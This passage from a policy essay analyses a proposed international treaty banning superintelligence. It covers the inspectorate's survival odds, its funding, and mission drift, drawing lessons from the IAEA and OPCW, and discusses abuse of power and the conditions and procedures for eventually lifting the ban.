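- About 52% were alive. They met at least once a year, and their members traded at least as much with one another as a standard economic model predicted.
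- About 38% were "zombies", which still met or kept some activity going although their members traded less than predicted.
- About 10% were dead, with no recorded activity.

Trade is a crude test of whether an organisation works, because it depends on much else. If the same proportions applied to AI inspectorates, only 58% of those that survived would be doing their job, so a 61% chance of surviving 50 years would mean a 35% chance of surviving and still working. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since a trade bloc is very different from an inspectorate.

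Gray also found that bodies were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently and their headquarters were in an attractive city. The study estimated how easily an organisation could recruit from the extra pay that American diplomats get for hardship posts. The Caribbean Community, for example, struggled to fill senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana, as the city became poorer and more violent. An AI secretariat in Vienna or Geneva would avoid that problem, but independence would be harder to arrange, because the MIRI draft lets the United States or China veto any secretariat decision.

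A zombie inspectorate might be worse than none if it kept publishing reports after governments had stopped admitting its inspectors or filling its posts, because the public might believe that someone was still checking. In a later policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. An AI treaty could require the secretariat to publish its vacancies, completed inspections and unpaid dues every three months, so that any decline would be noticed early.

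### A budget that two governments control

The secretariat in the MIRI draft would need far more money than any existing inspectorate. Take the earlier example of 2,400 inspectors, and suppose that each costs $300,000 a year including pay, travel, equipment and support staff. The total is

2,400 × $300,000 = $720 million a year,

about eight times the OPCW's budget. With 10,000 inspectors, it would be $3 billion. The United States and China could easily afford either sum, so the main risk is that one of them stops wanting to pay.

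Scher and colleagues require consensus on the budget, so either of the two governments on the council could block the secretariat's funding, even if every other member country was willing to pay. If those two governments were the only payers and split the bill equally, one late payment would hold up half the budget, compared with the 22% that the OPCW can lose. Collecting dues from more countries would reduce this risk, but countries with no vote on the budget might reasonably object to paying for it.

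The effect of a full American or Chinese withdrawal is hard to predict from past cases. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) studied withdrawals from 532 bodies and found that they don't usually raise the risk of collapse. The departure of founding members does raise it, while the departure of economically powerful members is associated with better survival, often because the organisation reforms or the member returns. The United States and China would be both founders and economic powers. They would also be the countries the inspectorate most needed to watch, so the organisation could survive a withdrawal and still fail at its main task.

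A temporary loss of money could be nearly as serious as a collapse. If the chance of a serious funding gap were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Chemical weapons inspectors can often pause work for a month with little harm done, but in that time a violator with a large hidden data centre could finish a forbidden training run. Cameras and power meters would keep recording, and the inspectors whom the two governments pay directly might stay at their posts. But someone would have to respond to alarms, and checks in other countries would probably stop first.

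### Ways to protect the money

The simplest protection against a government that stops paying is to have members pay two years ahead. The others would then have two years to persuade it to resume or to replace its share. The United Nations and many of its agencies keep reserves to cover late dues, but these are too small to cover a long refusal by a large payer. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries asks donors to commit money for three years at a time, although donors can still be slow to deliver it.

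A treaty could also keep money flowing during a budget deadlock. When the European Union fails to agree on a budget in time, it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, adjusted for inflation, funding would continue unless the American and Chinese governments agreed to cut it.

A charge on chips would make the secretariat less dependent on governments. If the world replaced 4 million AI chips a year at about $31,000 each, a 1% levy would raise about $1.2 billion a year. The secretariat could collect it from the few companies that make the chips, where inspectors would already be counting output. Two existing schemes work similarly. Nuclear plants and other licence holders pay most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs, and companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into international funds that compensate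 people for tanker spills.

Under a sales levy, the secretariat would lose money if the council limited chip production and gain money if production rose. An annual fee on registered chips would be steadier. With 20 million chips on the register, $36 a chip would raise the full $720 million. The fee is too small to make hiding chips worthwhile by itself. However, a government in a dispute with the secretariat could order its companies to stop paying.

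The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856, kept the lower river open to trade. It collected dues from ships, which protected it when members paid late, and it could borrow on private markets. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it was one of only three European regional bodies, out of twelve, to survive the First World War. The victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey but kept the organisation, probably because it had skills and authority that were hard to replace. Its income could not protect it when the balance of power in the region shifted again, and it closed in 1939.

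An endowment would go furthest. Founders would pay a large sum once, and the secretariat would live on the returns. At a spending rate of 4% a year, a budget of $720 million would need

$720 million ÷ 0.04 = $18 billion.

The Crop Trust, an international organisation that supports seed collections, funds its work from a much smaller endowment. Governments are likely to give most generously when they sign a treaty, because they are most afraid then, and an endowment would let those contributions provide income for decades. But China might not trust an $18 billion endowment invested in New York or London, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Members would also lose one way to restrain a secretariat that abused its powers.

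Advance payment and an automatic budget would be the easiest of these options to include in a treaty, and they address the OPCW's problem in November. A fee on registered chips could replace part of the members' dues once the register was working. None of these options would help much if both large powers lost interest.

### Would support fade if the ban worked?

If a ban worked, thirty years might pass without the disaster it was meant to prevent. People who thought superintelligence was deadly would credit the ban with saving the world, while those who thought it was harmless would call the ban a waste. Both groups would have expected no disaster, so its absence would not settle the argument. The benefits people had given up, such as medicines a more capable AI might have found, would also be easier to imagine than the danger.

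Older weapons treaties had more to remind people of their purpose. The founders of the IAEA remembered Hiroshima, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed Iraq's gas attacks of the 1980s. Even so, the OPCW's budget has shrunk in real terms. It rose from about €75 million in 2010 to €83 million today, but euro-area prices rose by around 40%, so the budget buys about a fifth less. This is partly because the OPCW has less to do, as the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles in 2023. The American arrears are weak evidence that governments neglect treaties that have succeeded, because the Trump administration has also cut money for many other international bodies.

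The treaty that protects the ozone layer has kept its support for almost forty years, even though it has largely succeeded. But scientists can measure the ozone hole every year, and industry found affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals. An AI ban would have no comparable measurement of the danger. Researchers might partly fill this gap by testing existing models for dangerous behaviour and publishing the results. If the tests kept finding problems, people would have a current reason to support the ban, and if the problems disappeared, that would be useful evidence about whether to end it.

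The secretariat could also provide services that members would not want to lose. The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, which gives their governments a reason to support the agency even if they are not worried about nuclear weapons. An AI secretariat might offer secure computing for hospitals and universities, or warn members about cyberattacks by existing AI. Adding such services would fit Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that general-purpose bodies tend to last longer than those that deal only with economic matters. The services could also draw money and attention away from inspection.

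## Mission drift, abuse of power and ending the ban

An inspectorate that runs secure computing for hospitals has a second job, and the second job can outgrow the first. Mission drift is an institution's gradual movement away from its original task. In an AI inspectorate it could take four forms:

- widening the mandate, for instance from superintelligence to fake videos or home computers
- loosening the limits, through exemptions that grow in number and size
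- promoting the technology that the staff are there to police
- becoming a tool in members' disputes about something else

### Why international organisations stray

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that organisations can defeat their own stated aims for years without losing support. Many theories of international relations assume instead that governments abandon an organisation when it stops serving them. Barnett and Finnemore blame bureaucracy, because the fixed rules and specialist departments that officials use to handle complicated work can undermine an organisation's aims in five ways. The last column of the table applies each one to an AI inspectorate.

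| What goes wrong | Barnett and Finnemore's example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules become ends in themselves | UN officials held elections after civil wars because an election marked a mission as finished, even where it might worsen ethnic conflict | Inspectors count FLOP accurately while better methods make the count meaningless |
| Officials apply one rule everywhere | The International Monetary Fund prescribed budget cuts in Asia, as in Latin America, though the Asian governments had not overspent | A hospital and a former AI company face the same checks |
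| Exceptions become normal | The UN refugee agency gradually lowered its barriers to sending refugees home | Each exemption becomes the precedent for a larger one |
| Staff stop listening to outsiders | World Bank economists described Lesotho in terms that suited the bank's projects but not the country | Staff who all expect superintelligence to be fatal dismiss evidence that it is safe |
| Departments pursue different aims | The refugee agency's lawyers defended refugees' rights while its regional offices gave more weight to governments' wishes | One division wants lower limits while another wants to help medical researchers |

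Barnett and Finnemore expect these problems to be worse when an organisation has a vague mission, gets little feedback on its results, and employs people with the same professional training. An AI inspectorate would have clear daily tasks, because its limits are numerical. But it would get very little feedback from the absence of a disaster, and it would recruit many of its experts from one small profession.

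These are tendencies rather than laws, and Barnett and Finnemore do not conclude that international organisations are bad. They also accept that governments' demands can matter more than an organisation's habits, and the records of the IAEA and the OPCW suggest that those demands usually do.

### The IAEA: promoter and inspector

The IAEA lost its main purpose before it opened. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted it to draw down American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither country could launch a knock-out attack. He also had three other tasks in mind. Fischer, in *Looking back*, a history written for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, says that by 1957 none of the four was a near-term prospect.

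The agency instead began with two jobs, promoting nuclear energy and safeguarding it, according to Grumm, a former head of its safeguards department. In the early 1960s the United States began to hand over the checks on its own nuclear exports to the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then greatly increased the number of countries and plants to inspect. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (Mayhew and Kirsten, 2023) reports that safeguards became the largest part of the budget in the late 1970s.

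Many poorer members had joined for help with nuclear technology and resented the change. According to IAEA minutes, Zaire's delegate complained in a debate on the 1981 budget that safeguards had once again received the largest share. Members had already agreed in 1971 to let poorer countries pay less than their normal share of safeguards costs. They began phasing out this discount in 2006, a process set to take up to 25 years for the poorest countries.

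The division of the IAEA's regular budget has hardly changed in recent years. Safeguards received 38% in 2014 and 39% in 2026. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €127 million for 2026, or 29%, to the three promotional programmes, which cover nuclear power, other uses of nuclear technology and managing technical aid. Mayhew and Kirsten say the balance between promotion and the agency's other work is usually the main dispute in budget talks. Governments on both sides have in effect kept that balance stable.

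But the regular budget understates the money for promotion. The agency also expected €129 million for technical aid projects in 2026, most of it from a separate fund. With that money, promotion receives about €256 million, compared with €171 million for safeguards. The comparison is rough, because voluntary contributions also pay for some safeguards work.

The agency's tasks have widened much more than one would guess from its budget shares. It now has programmes on cancer care, food, plastic pollution and diseases that spread from animals. In a June 2026 statement to the board, its Director General warned that the war in the Middle East put nuclear safety at risk and offered to verify a future agreement with Iran (IAEA 2026). Few of these tasks were on Eisenhower's list, but members asked for most of them.

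The IAEA both promotes nuclear power and inspects nuclear programs, and it is unclear whether promotion has made it a worse inspector. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the IAEA had given more than $55 million in technical aid over about a decade to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, two of which had hidden nuclear work from its inspectors. But aid also gives poorer countries a reason to accept inspections, and members can withdraw it. In 2007 the board suspended 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects in Iran.

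*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a commentary from the think tank Chatham House, calls the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. This seems generous, since Iran hid nuclear work for 18 years. But there is little evidence that the agency's promotion of nuclear energy caused these failures.

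Iraq before 1991 fits Barnett and Finnemore's theory best. Inspectors correctly counted the declared fuel at Tuwaitha but missed the secret enrichment nearby, so a rule about accounting had replaced the aim of preventing a bomb. But that rule came from governments, including West Germany and Japan, which had insisted on narrow inspections around 1970 to protect their nuclear industries. The agency's staff then became too comfortable with the limit.

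Members have also tried to use inspectors against one another. Inter Press Service describes a report that blames both sides for politicising the IAEA. Developing countries shielded Iran diplomatically, while a senior American official reportedly pressed the agency's head to follow the American line by reminding him that "we pay 25 percent of your budget". In a more serious case, American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the work of the separate UN inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the UN replaced their organisation later that year.

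### The OPCW: naming the attacker

For its first 21 years, the OPCW could report that someone had used chemical weapons but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team from the UN and the OPCW to identify attackers in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's work in November 2017.

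Britain then proposed giving the job to the OPCW alone. In June 2018 members approved this by 82 votes to 24, more than the required two thirds of votes cast. Russia objected that the decision changed the treaty without an amendment, that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that it would turn a technical body into a political one. In November, Russia and China proposed that a group of experts review the new power, and members rejected this by 82 votes to 30.

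Russia's legal argument had some force, because the convention does not expressly give the staff this job, and a single member's vote could have blocked a formal amendment. But Russia preferred to give the job to a body where it had a veto, which it had just used. Supporters argued that the convention already lets members take the measures needed to make countries comply with it.

The new power made an existing dispute more important. On 7 April 2018 an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed dozens of people. In March 2019 OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the weapon was a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. They had examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed. Only government forces had helicopters, so if the cylinders had fallen from the air, the government was responsible.

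Two months later someone leaked an assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson, who thought it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand. Another leak showed that a second inspector had complained in 2018 that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria cited both men to support their claim that rebels had staged the attack.

The OPCW replied in February 2020 that Henderson had not belonged to the investigating team and had worked with incomplete information. The second inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Outside experts in three countries had separately studied the cylinders and got results consistent with a fall from above. After considering the staging theory, the OPCW's new attribution team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had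 dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people.

The OPCW had the stronger evidence but handled the disagreement badly. It could have published the dissenting assessment along with its reasons for rejecting it, instead of responding after a leak. An AI secretariat will face similar disputes, for example over whether a power reading shows forbidden training. A rule requiring it to attach any written dissents to each finding would make those dissents less useful to a government looking for a scandal.

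José Bustani, the OPCW's first head, was among those who asked it to hear the dissenting inspectors. In 2002 the United States had accused him of mismanagement and persuaded members to dismiss him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have complicated American plans for war. A tribunal for international staff ruled the next year that his dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get the job back. The MIRI draft would protect a Director-General somewhat better, since the United States and China would both have to agree to a recall.

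The OPCW's main task changed in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. Its inspectors had spent much of the previous 25 years watching that destruction. The organisation now concentrates on preventing new chemical weapons. It inspects chemical plants, investigates Syria, trains national officials and runs a new research centre near The Hague. Prevention was always part of its job, because the convention bans chemical weapons permanently, even if a cynic might see the new focus as an excuse to keep the organisation open.

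### When is a change worth making?

A change is more likely to be useful adaptation than drift if it serves the purpose written into the treaty and members chose it openly under their own rules. The IAEA's Additional Protocol meets both tests, because it helps inspectors find secret bomb programmes and applies only to countries that accept it. The OPCW's power to name attackers clearly serves the ban on chemical weapons, though Russia disputes that members followed the rules. The IAEA's work on plastic pollution does little for safeguards or nuclear power, but it does no harm if it keeps members loyal and doesn't take money from inspection.

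The refugee agency's changes fail the second question. According to Barnett and Finnemore, the agency's standards fell as small exceptions accumulated, not through any single decision. After enough staff had left, their successors might not have known that anyone had thought the practice risky.

### Pressure to loosen the limits

Small exceptions are also the most likely way for an AI ban to weaken. The MIRI draft makes it easier to loosen the rules for one project than to tighten them for everyone. Training runs that the secretariat exempts as safe may exceed the main limit, and an exemption stands unless the United States or China vetoes it, but an emergency cut in the limits lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

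Suppose a hospital network gets permission for a run slightly above the limit, and each year someone wins approval for a run 50% larger than the last. After *n* years the largest exempted run is 1.5ⁿ times the original limit. It matches Grok 4, at 500 times the limit, when

1.5ⁿ = 500, so n = ln 500 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 15 years.

No official would have approved more than a modest step. Each applicant could point to real patients, while the added risk from one more run would be impossible to measure. The secretariat could resist this drift by judging every request against the original limit rather than the latest exemption, publishing its reasons, and making exemptions expire.

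Military pressure is harder to resist. The American and Chinese vetoes protect a rule well when only one of the two governments wants to relax it, but both might want exemptions for their own armed forces. Each could let the other's pass, and no other member could stop them. The draft already allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that such differences could damage the agreement if other countries thought them unfair.

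### Pressure to widen the ban

Better training methods, by contrast, would create pressure to control ordinary computing. Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold a year, so the cluster size at which monitoring starts would have to fall to a third each year to give the same assurance. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years, and a good gaming computer soon afterwards. The research controls are meant to prevent this, but Scher and colleagues say that the threshold might still have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, and that the secretariat might restrict research on consumer hardware that is good at training AI.

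Some rules in the draft already reach beyond AI. Its category of "advanced" chips starts with manufacturing technology from around 2011, which companies still use to make chips for cars and televisions. Members could trade such chips freely with one another, but would need the secretariat's permission to sell them to countries outside the treaty. The draft's definition of AI is also so broad that its drafters say it needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers.

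Afina and Lewis think the nuclear comparison is basically flawed because few people need plutonium, while AI is general-purpose software that every part of society uses. They think IAEA-style checks could not contain it. The chip register and power meters partly address this objection for large training runs, but not for a future in which small runs are dangerous.

Lowering a limit to keep up with better methods would be adaptation, because it preserves the ban's original purpose, while using the ban's inspectors to look for pirated films, fake videos or banned political writing would be drift. Both need the same powers, and a government that has them for one purpose will be tempted to use them for the other.

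### Would the ban help authoritarian governments?

Critics of a ban can make a strong case from the treaty text alone that its powers could be abused. Officials could turn off data centres, track researchers, punish them for publishing forbidden ideas, and change the list of forbidden topics. Inspectors might also read a sample of what people asked their AI systems. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence should count as a crime against humanity. A government could use these powers to silence a computer scientist it found inconvenient.

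Scher and colleagues agree that governments could misuse parts of the agreement, but argue that the alternative is much worse. If a company succeeded in building a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history with little public oversight, and they could use it to make their rule permanent. A ban would give societies time to prepare for that danger. Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that international control, narrow powers and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

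The main argument is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon and would obey its owners, but weaker to someone who doubts either point or prefers milder regulation to both a race and a ban. American surveillance offers little reassurance, since it shows how far such powers can grow in a democracy. The treaty would also let governments keep using today's models, which can read millions of private messages.

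The danger to ordinary citizens also depends on the scale of the monitoring. At first it would cover a few thousand sites and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, and most people would never meet an inspector. The danger would grow if the limits had to be lowered far enough to cover home computers. The liberty case against the ban therefore depends partly on how well the research controls work, although those controls are among the most intrusive parts of the treaty.

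### Courts, audits and narrow powers

Courts can restrain such powers if someone can argue against the government. The secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused about a dozen of some 34,000 requests, though it made the government change others. It also approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. After Edward Snowden revealed that programme, its opponents could sue in an ordinary court, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not permit it.

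Under the MIRI draft, researchers can ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change the boundaries of restricted work, but they have no independent body to appeal to. A treaty could create a tribunal where a researcher or company could challenge a classification, a refused training run or a penalty. It would be most useful to people in countries without independent courts, such as China, though their governments might ignore its rulings. A tribunal can also find an abuse unlawful without undoing it, as happened in the Bustani case.

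Outside audits would also help, because organisations are bad at judging themselves. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer's claim that the UN's reviews of its failed mission in Somalia were designed to reveal nothing embarrassing. *Accountability and bureaucratic pathologies in international organizations* argues that greater accountability could change the internal culture that causes such failures. For an AI secretariat, auditors might check every year how many exemptions it had granted, how often it had read users' conversations, and whether inspectors had used the information for anything else. The auditors would need access to secret material, and neither the secretariat nor the council should be able to choose them alone.

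The simplest protection is to collect less data. If an automatic check can report only whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, nobody can use the report to identify a dissident. The treaty could also forbid police and intelligence services from using inspection data for any other purpose, and make such evidence inadmissible in court. The draft's rule that the secretariat must share everything with the American and Chinese governments would weaken these protections.

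These safeguards would do little against a government that was already authoritarian, because it can watch its scientists without a treaty. They would be more useful in democracies, and for stopping one country from using the inspectorate to spy on another's citizens.

### What would have to be true before the ban ended?

Scher and colleagues do not want the ban to last forever. The final stage of the path they sketch is the "safe implementation of superintelligence". The treaty text has no rule for reaching that stage, and the conditions for lifting the ban appear only as suggestions in their explanation of the treaty.

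The table combines the two conditions in the 2025 statement on superintelligence with the longer, more technical MIRI list. Scher and colleagues add that leaders may want solutions to wider problems, such as unemployment.

| Condition | Proposed in | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus on safety | 2025 statement | surveys, a report by a scientific panel | deciding who counts as an expert |
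| Strong public support | 2025 statement | polls, votes in parliaments, referendums | some countries do not allow free debate |
| A safety research field with years of success | MIRI list | problems that researchers predicted and then solved | success with weak AI may not carry over to stronger AI |
| Agreement that the methods work for superintelligence | MIRI list | theory, tests on gradually stronger models | nobody can test a superintelligence safely beforehand |
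| Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI | MIRI list | security tests, inspection records | one theft could undo them |
| A cautious development project under worldwide monitoring | MIRI list | a working organisation with agreed rules | rivals must share control of it |

A scientific consensus is a long way off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments would have to decide in advance what survey result would count as a consensus. They might require that nine in ten qualified researchers put the risk below 1%. Even that result would be hard to interpret after a thirty-year ban, because few respondents would have trained a large model.

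A ban on large training runs would also slow the safety research needed to meet the technical conditions for ending it. Safety researchers learn a great deal by experimenting on capable models, and critics of a long halt argue that the best way to make progress is to build the strongest models that people can still control and use them to help with the research. Supporters reply that a model capable of solving the hard problems may already be too dangerous to trust. The draft leaves room for some experiments, since "safety evaluations" are among the activities that the secretariat may exempt. Whether the ban lasted ten years or fifty could depend on how generously the secretariat granted these exemptions.

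The ban might also end even if no condition for lifting it has been met. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A government that stopped trusting the inspectors might choose to race even if it still thought the technology was deadly.

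### Who would decide?

The secretariat would know the most about AI safety, but its staff would have an interest in keeping the ban. If the ban ended completely, thousands of inspectors could lose their jobs. Staff who had spent their careers preventing superintelligence would also find it hard to declare the danger over, even if they had no money at stake.

Under the MIRI plan, inspectors might instead be too eager to end the ban, because the plan ends in a monitored project to build superintelligence. That project would still need inspectors, and they might want to supervise something so important. The agency would then be promoting the technology it policed, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Guaranteed pensions and redundancy pay would reduce the bias towards keeping the ban. To address the bias towards ending it, governments could have separate organisations do the building and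 the inspecting.

Governments could instead ask an independent panel whether the technical conditions were met. Its members would serve a single term, hold no job or shares in an AI company, and publish any dissent. Each government would still try to appoint scientists who shared its views, and much of the evidence would be secret. But a public finding would make it harder for a company or the secretariat to settle the question in private.

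The council would still make the political decision, and the United States or China could veto an end to the ban. International lawyers call this the "reverse veto": when a measure has no end date, a single powerful government can block its removal. In 1991 the Security Council said that its ban on Iraqi oil exports would end once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. American investigators later concluded that Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year, but Iraq hid the evidence and could not prove the destruction. In 1997 the United States announced that it opposed lifting the sanctions even if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. The sanctions lasted until the American invasion in 2003.

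A similar deadlock could arise over AI. Suppose that after twenty years an expert panel finds that superintelligence can be built safely, and American companies are in the best position to build it. China could refuse to lift the ban just to avoid losing the race that would follow. The United States would then have to wait, or leave the treaty and give up its chips. Supporters of a ban might accept the delay, since they consider it much less harmful than a mistake. But the delay would also harm people whose diseases a safe and more capable AI could have cured.

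The veto gives no protection if both governments want to end the ban too early. They could agree to lift it because their companies were impatient, even if the panel and the other members objected. Lifting the ban should therefore require the panel to certify that the technical conditions had been met, and then a large majority of all members to agree. The two governments could still withdraw, but they would have to do so openly.

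### A fixed term or no end date?

A ban could leave the decision about how long it lasts until later, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. In 1968, some American allies, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever. The negotiators therefore gave the treaty a 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

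The members met in New York in April and May 1995. Indonesia and several others wanted renewable terms of 25 years, so that countries without nuclear weapons could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. The United States and its allies wanted no end date, and more than a hundred members sponsored a resolution to that effect. The conference adopted it without a vote, together with promises to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996, pursue disarmament and work for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

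The extension made the treaty more secure, but it took away the other members' best source of leverage. Once they had given up their right to end the treaty, they had little left to threaten except withdrawal. The test ban is still not in force, the Middle East still has no such zone, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document.

For AI, the most important choice is what happens if governments cannot agree.

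| Rule | If the United States and China disagree | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No end date (MIRI draft) | the ban continues | it outlasts its purpose |
| Fixed term that both must renew | the ban ends | a race starts on a known date |
| Fixed term, then a majority vote (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | the other members decide | the losing power leaves |

If both powers had to renew the ban at the end of each fixed term, either could end it by refusing. Suppose the term is ten years and the chance of renewal is 90% each time. The ban would need four renewals to last 50 years, and the chance of getting all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the chance of each renewal is 80%, that figure falls to 41%. The chance of renewal might fall as each deadline approached, because companies would hire researchers and plan data centres in case the ban lapsed, and each government would see the other side preparing.

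A fixed term would have advantages too. Governments might sign a ten-year ban when they would refuse a permanent one. Officials would have to defend the ban with current evidence at each renewal, which would make it harder for an inspectorate to continue out of habit. A government that abused its powers would also risk losing them at the next renewal.

A compromise would set a formal review every ten years but let the ban continue unless members voted to change it. For the first two or three reviews, ending the ban might require the agreement of both the United States and China. After that, a large majority of members could overrule a single veto if the panel had certified that the technical conditions had been met. Because neither country could be overruled during the ban's first generation, both might be more willing to sign.

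The council could also end the ban gradually, raising the training limit in steps and waiting after each one to see how the new models behaved. If the limit tripled every six months, it would take about three years to rise from 10²⁴ FLOP back to the compute used to train Grok 4. Inspectors would keep their access throughout, so governments could stop at any step if a model showed dangerous abilities. This would work only if the dangers appeared gradually and nobody used the higher limits to hide a much larger run.
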